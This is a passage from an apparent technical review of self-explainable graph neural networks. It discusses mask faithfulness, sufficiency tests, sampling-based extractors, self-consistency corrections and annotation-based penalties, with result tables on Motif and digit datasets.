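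Azzolin and colleagues added the missing safeguards to existing methods. The table shows some of the results on Motif2, a variant of GOOD-Motif, and on coloured digits, both with shifted test data:

| Method | Motif2, accuracy | Motif2, faithfulness | Digits, accuracy | Digits, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 85% | 58 | 26% | 48 |
| LECI, weighted pooling | 86% | 59 | 58% | 58 |
| LECI, weighted pooling, hard scores, no virtual node | 79% | 55 | 75% | 61 |
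| CIGA | 46% | 38 | 23% | 36 |
| CIGA, weighted pooling | 45% | 54 | 23% | 43 |
| GSAT | 75% | 58 | 25% | 48 |
| GSAT, weighted pooling | 59% | 60 | 30% | 48 |
| GSAT, hard scores | 86% | 42 | 14% | 44 |

Weighted pooling raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases, excluding a drug-activity dataset and a sentence dataset. LECI's gain on the digits is the most striking, but the LECI paper reported 51.8% on what seems to be the same test, so part of the gain may only make up for a weak baseline.

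Greater faithfulness can also lower accuracy, as it did for GSAT on Motif2. The subgraphs that GSAT and CIGA extract from Motif2 overlap poorly with the true motif, at about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network that relies more on the wrong subgraph makes more mistakes. Hard scores have unpredictable effects, and in a separate experiment on Motif2 they lowered GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53%, probably because gradient descent works poorly with exact zeros.

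On the drug-activity and sentence datasets, the extracted subgraphs covered almost the whole graph with nearly equal scores. A plain GIN scored 69.7% on the first and 79.7% on the second, about the same as the three methods. This fits the suspicion that molecules often have no small causal subgraph to extract.

### What invariance requires

A network that finds the exact causal subgraph can still fail on new backgrounds. If the explanation is not strictly sufficient, some change to the background alters the prediction, so the prediction is not invariant. Azzolin and colleagues turn this into a bound. The gap between the average probability of the right label on familiar graphs and on shifted ones is at most

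k₁ · (error in the selected edges) + k₂ · (error in the node features) + (lack of sufficiency),

where each term adds up the values for both kinds of graph, and k₁ and k₂ measure how sharply the network reacts to changes. Papers on invariant learning usually try to reduce only the errors in the subgraph and leave the last term unchecked.

The bound limits only the gap, so a network that does equally badly on both kinds of graph also satisfies it. In experiments with LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three motif datasets, networks with a higher combined score for invariance and faithfulness had a smaller gap (correlation −0.83). This correlation is based on nine data points, and the combined score cannot separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of finding the right subgraph.

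### Averaging graphs or averaging predictions

In *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) mathematically analyse a further problem with soft masks. If the mask weights are probabilities of keeping each edge, the network should average its predictions over the possible subgraphs. Most methods instead average the subgraphs into one weighted graph and make a single prediction from it.

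A weighted graph and an average over random subgraphs give different results even for a linear network with two rounds of message passing. Suppose a message travels from u to v and back along an edge with weight 0.5. In the weighted graph, it returns with strength 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If random subgraphs include the edge with probability 0.5, the edge is either present for both steps or missing for both, so the average strength is 0.5. Soft masks therefore misstate how much an uncertain edge contributes, and this error also distorts the training of the edge selector.

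Their method, GMT, has two versions. One applies the mask in a single round of message passing, where the two averages agree for a linear network. The other samples many subgraphs and averages the predictions, then freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier on its output. With a GIN on Spurious-Motif, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 | AUC, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
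|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 47.5% | 43.6% | 45.4% | 74.5% | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| GMT, single round | 47.7% | 53.1% | 46.2% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| GMT, sampling, original classifier | 46.9% | 48.8% | 46.8% | 85.5% | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| GMT, sampling, new classifier | 60.1% | 54.3% | 55.8% | 85.5% | 84.7% | 73.5% |

Sampling makes the subgraphs much more plausible, but most of the accuracy gain comes only with the new classifier. Chen and colleagues explain that the original classifier can pick up spurious correlations while the extractor is still learning. Retraining the classifier in the same way changed GSAT's accuracy by less than three points, so the method needs both the better extractor and the new classifier. At b = 0.9, the single-round version ranks edges best but is almost ten points less accurate than the full method.

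Chen and colleagues tested whether predictions depend on the mask by replacing it with random ones and measuring how much the predictions changed. On two datasets, GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as those of the sampling approach. However, sensitivity to the mask is weak evidence that a model uses the motif. The network in the worked example ignores the motif, but its predictions would also change a lot under a random mask because it gets all its information from the mask's weights.

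### Masks that encode the label

An extractor can encode its own prediction in the subgraph it selects, even when its scores are hard. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to map green and violet to labels. It reaches perfect accuracy, although the explanation contains no red or blue nodes.

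They prove that solutions of this kind achieve the lowest possible loss for several methods, including GSAT, CAL and the single-round version of GMT. Penalizing large or informative subgraphs does not rule out these solutions, because an explanation cannot be smaller than one node.

Training does not always lead to this outcome. On superpixel digits without planted colours, GSAT was 94.7% accurate, and its explanations mostly covered the digit (an AUC of 82.5%). SMGNN, a network that directly penalises the size of the explanation, was 86.8% accurate but highlighted background patches (an AUC of 43.2%). DIR was 98% accurate on the red-and-blue task when it could keep only 1% of each graph, and some of its explanations consisted of green and violet nodes.

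Azzolin and colleagues propose EST, a stricter test of sufficiency. It keeps the explanation, randomly removes other nodes and edges, and rejects the explanation if the prediction changes in any of 50 attempts. On the digits, it rejected 99.5% of SMGNN's explanations and 2.4% of GSAT's. For networks deliberately trained to highlight the green and violet nodes, it rejected about half of the explanations, whereas a test that swaps backgrounds rejected at most 3%. EST cannot detect explanations that are too large, so GSAT passed it on a set of sentences by selecting the entire graph every time.

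Small explanations suit some tasks but not others. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, prove that if the label depends on whether a motif is present, the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction is also sufficient. It may not be necessary, because removing one house from a graph with two leaves the label unchanged. For the red-and-blue task, the smallest subgraph that preserves the answer "more blue" is a single blue node, which doesn't show that the answer depends on counting. They therefore add a second channel for simple rules about node features and use the GNN to find motifs. This matched or outperformed standard self-explainable networks on three synthetic and five real datasets.

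### Explanations that change from run to run

Explanations can also be unstable. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that networks trained with different random seeds highlight different edges. They attribute this to weak limits on explanation size, which allow edges the prediction does not need. They recommend combining the explanations of several networks.

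Even a single trained network can select different edges when it receives its own explanation as input. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that masking changes the messages around each edge. Edges that the network has learned to score high or low keep their scores, while the scores of other edges change with their surroundings. In BA-2Motifs, a dataset with no planted shortcut, the scores that changed were mainly those of edges outside the motif.

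Their correction lowers the score m of each edge in proportion to Δ, the difference between the two passes:

new score = max(0, (1 − η · Δ) · m).

For example, a base edge might score 0.8 in the first pass and 0.3 in the second, and a motif edge 0.7 and 0.65. With η = 1, the corrected scores are 0.40 and 0.67, so the motif edge now ranks first. The correction cannot help if the network has firmly learned a shortcut, because the shortcut's edges would score high in both passes.

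Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, apply a similar idea to Spurious-Motif. They run a trained GSAT extractor repeatedly on its own output and multiply the masks, so an edge's score can fall but never rise. An optional fine-tuning step trains the network for this repeated use. With a GIN, they report:

| Method | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 | AUC, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
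|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 52.7% | 49.1% | 44.2% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 72.0% |
| With self-reflection | 53.4% | 47.9% | 44.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| With fine-tuning as well | 54.1% | 49.2% | 42.5% | 84.4% | 84.0% | 80.1% |

At b = 0.9, the AUC rises by more than eight points while accuracy stays the same or falls slightly. The classifier may not depend much on the ranking, or it may be poorly suited to the weaker masks that multiplication produces. For the Local Extremum network, which Wu and colleagues used for DIR, fine-tuning instead raised accuracy at b = 0.7 from 45.8% to 58.0% and AUC by less than five points.

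### Corrections from people

Training a network to highlight the nodes that people mark as correct can fix its mask without making its predictions depend on those nodes. Azzolin and colleagues showed this in a 2026 paper using CPatchMNIST, a dataset they created by colouring patches in two corners of the digit graphs according to the label. They trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight only the digit and its immediate surroundings, and both networks matched this explanation almost perfectly, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 99%. But the predictions still depended on the corner colours. When the researchers replaced these with the colours assigned to other digits, accuracy fell from about 100% to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN.

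XIGL, the method of Younesian and colleagues, penalises the network's actual sensitivity to irrelevant nodes instead of correcting a mask. Its loss is

L = CE + λ · Σ (1 − e_j) · s_j² / Σ s_j², with both sums over the nodes j.

CE is the ordinary classification loss, and e_j is 1 for nodes marked relevant and 0 for the rest. The slope s_j measures how much the network's output changes with a small change in node j's features. If a relevant node has a slope of 1 and an irrelevant one a slope of 3, the penalty is 9/10. Shrinking both slopes by the same factor leaves the penalty at 9/10, so the network can lower it only by increasing the relevant node's slope relative to the irrelevant one's.

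GIN's accuracy on ER-color rises from 52.9% to 74.2% when every training graph has marks. The standard deviation over five seeds is 21 points, so results vary widely between runs. Three runs at 90% and two at 50%, the level of guessing, would give roughly these figures.

On CPatchMNIST, the penalty raises GIN's accuracy from a printed 0.2% to 33.4%. If the first figure is really a proportion (20%), the gain is 13 points instead of 33. Either way, 33.4% is far below the 95.7% that a plain GIN reached on uncoloured digits in tests by Miao and colleagues. The penalty makes GIN rely less on the corners but recovers only a small part of its ability to classify the digit.

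Marking every graph takes a lot of work, so Younesian and colleagues also tried marking fewer than 20% of the training graphs, chosen in rounds. On CPatchMNIST, GIN reached 32.7% with randomly chosen graphs, almost as much as when every training graph was marked. They expected the best graphs to mark would be those whose explanation concentrates on a few nodes, since a network that has learned a simple shortcut should have high confidence in it. This strategy had the highest average in three of eight combinations of network and dataset, and random choice had the highest in two. Standard deviations reached 27 points on ER-color, so the experiments do not establish which strategy is best.

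The marks supply information that pooled graphs and labels may lack. In the two-piece graphs, pooled data cannot show which piece is the cause, but a mark on one piece is enough to identify the cause. In ER-color, the telltale node predicts the label correctly in every training graph, so training on labels alone never penalises a network for using it.

An annotator also doesn't need to know the true cause. A chemist may not know which atoms make a compound mutagenic, but may recognise that an extra ion is there because a laboratory registers positives as salts. Marking only the ion as irrelevant would be enough to penalise the model for using it. Younesian and colleagues took their marks from the known structure of the generated graphs, so they have not tested how well the method works when real annotators make mistakes.
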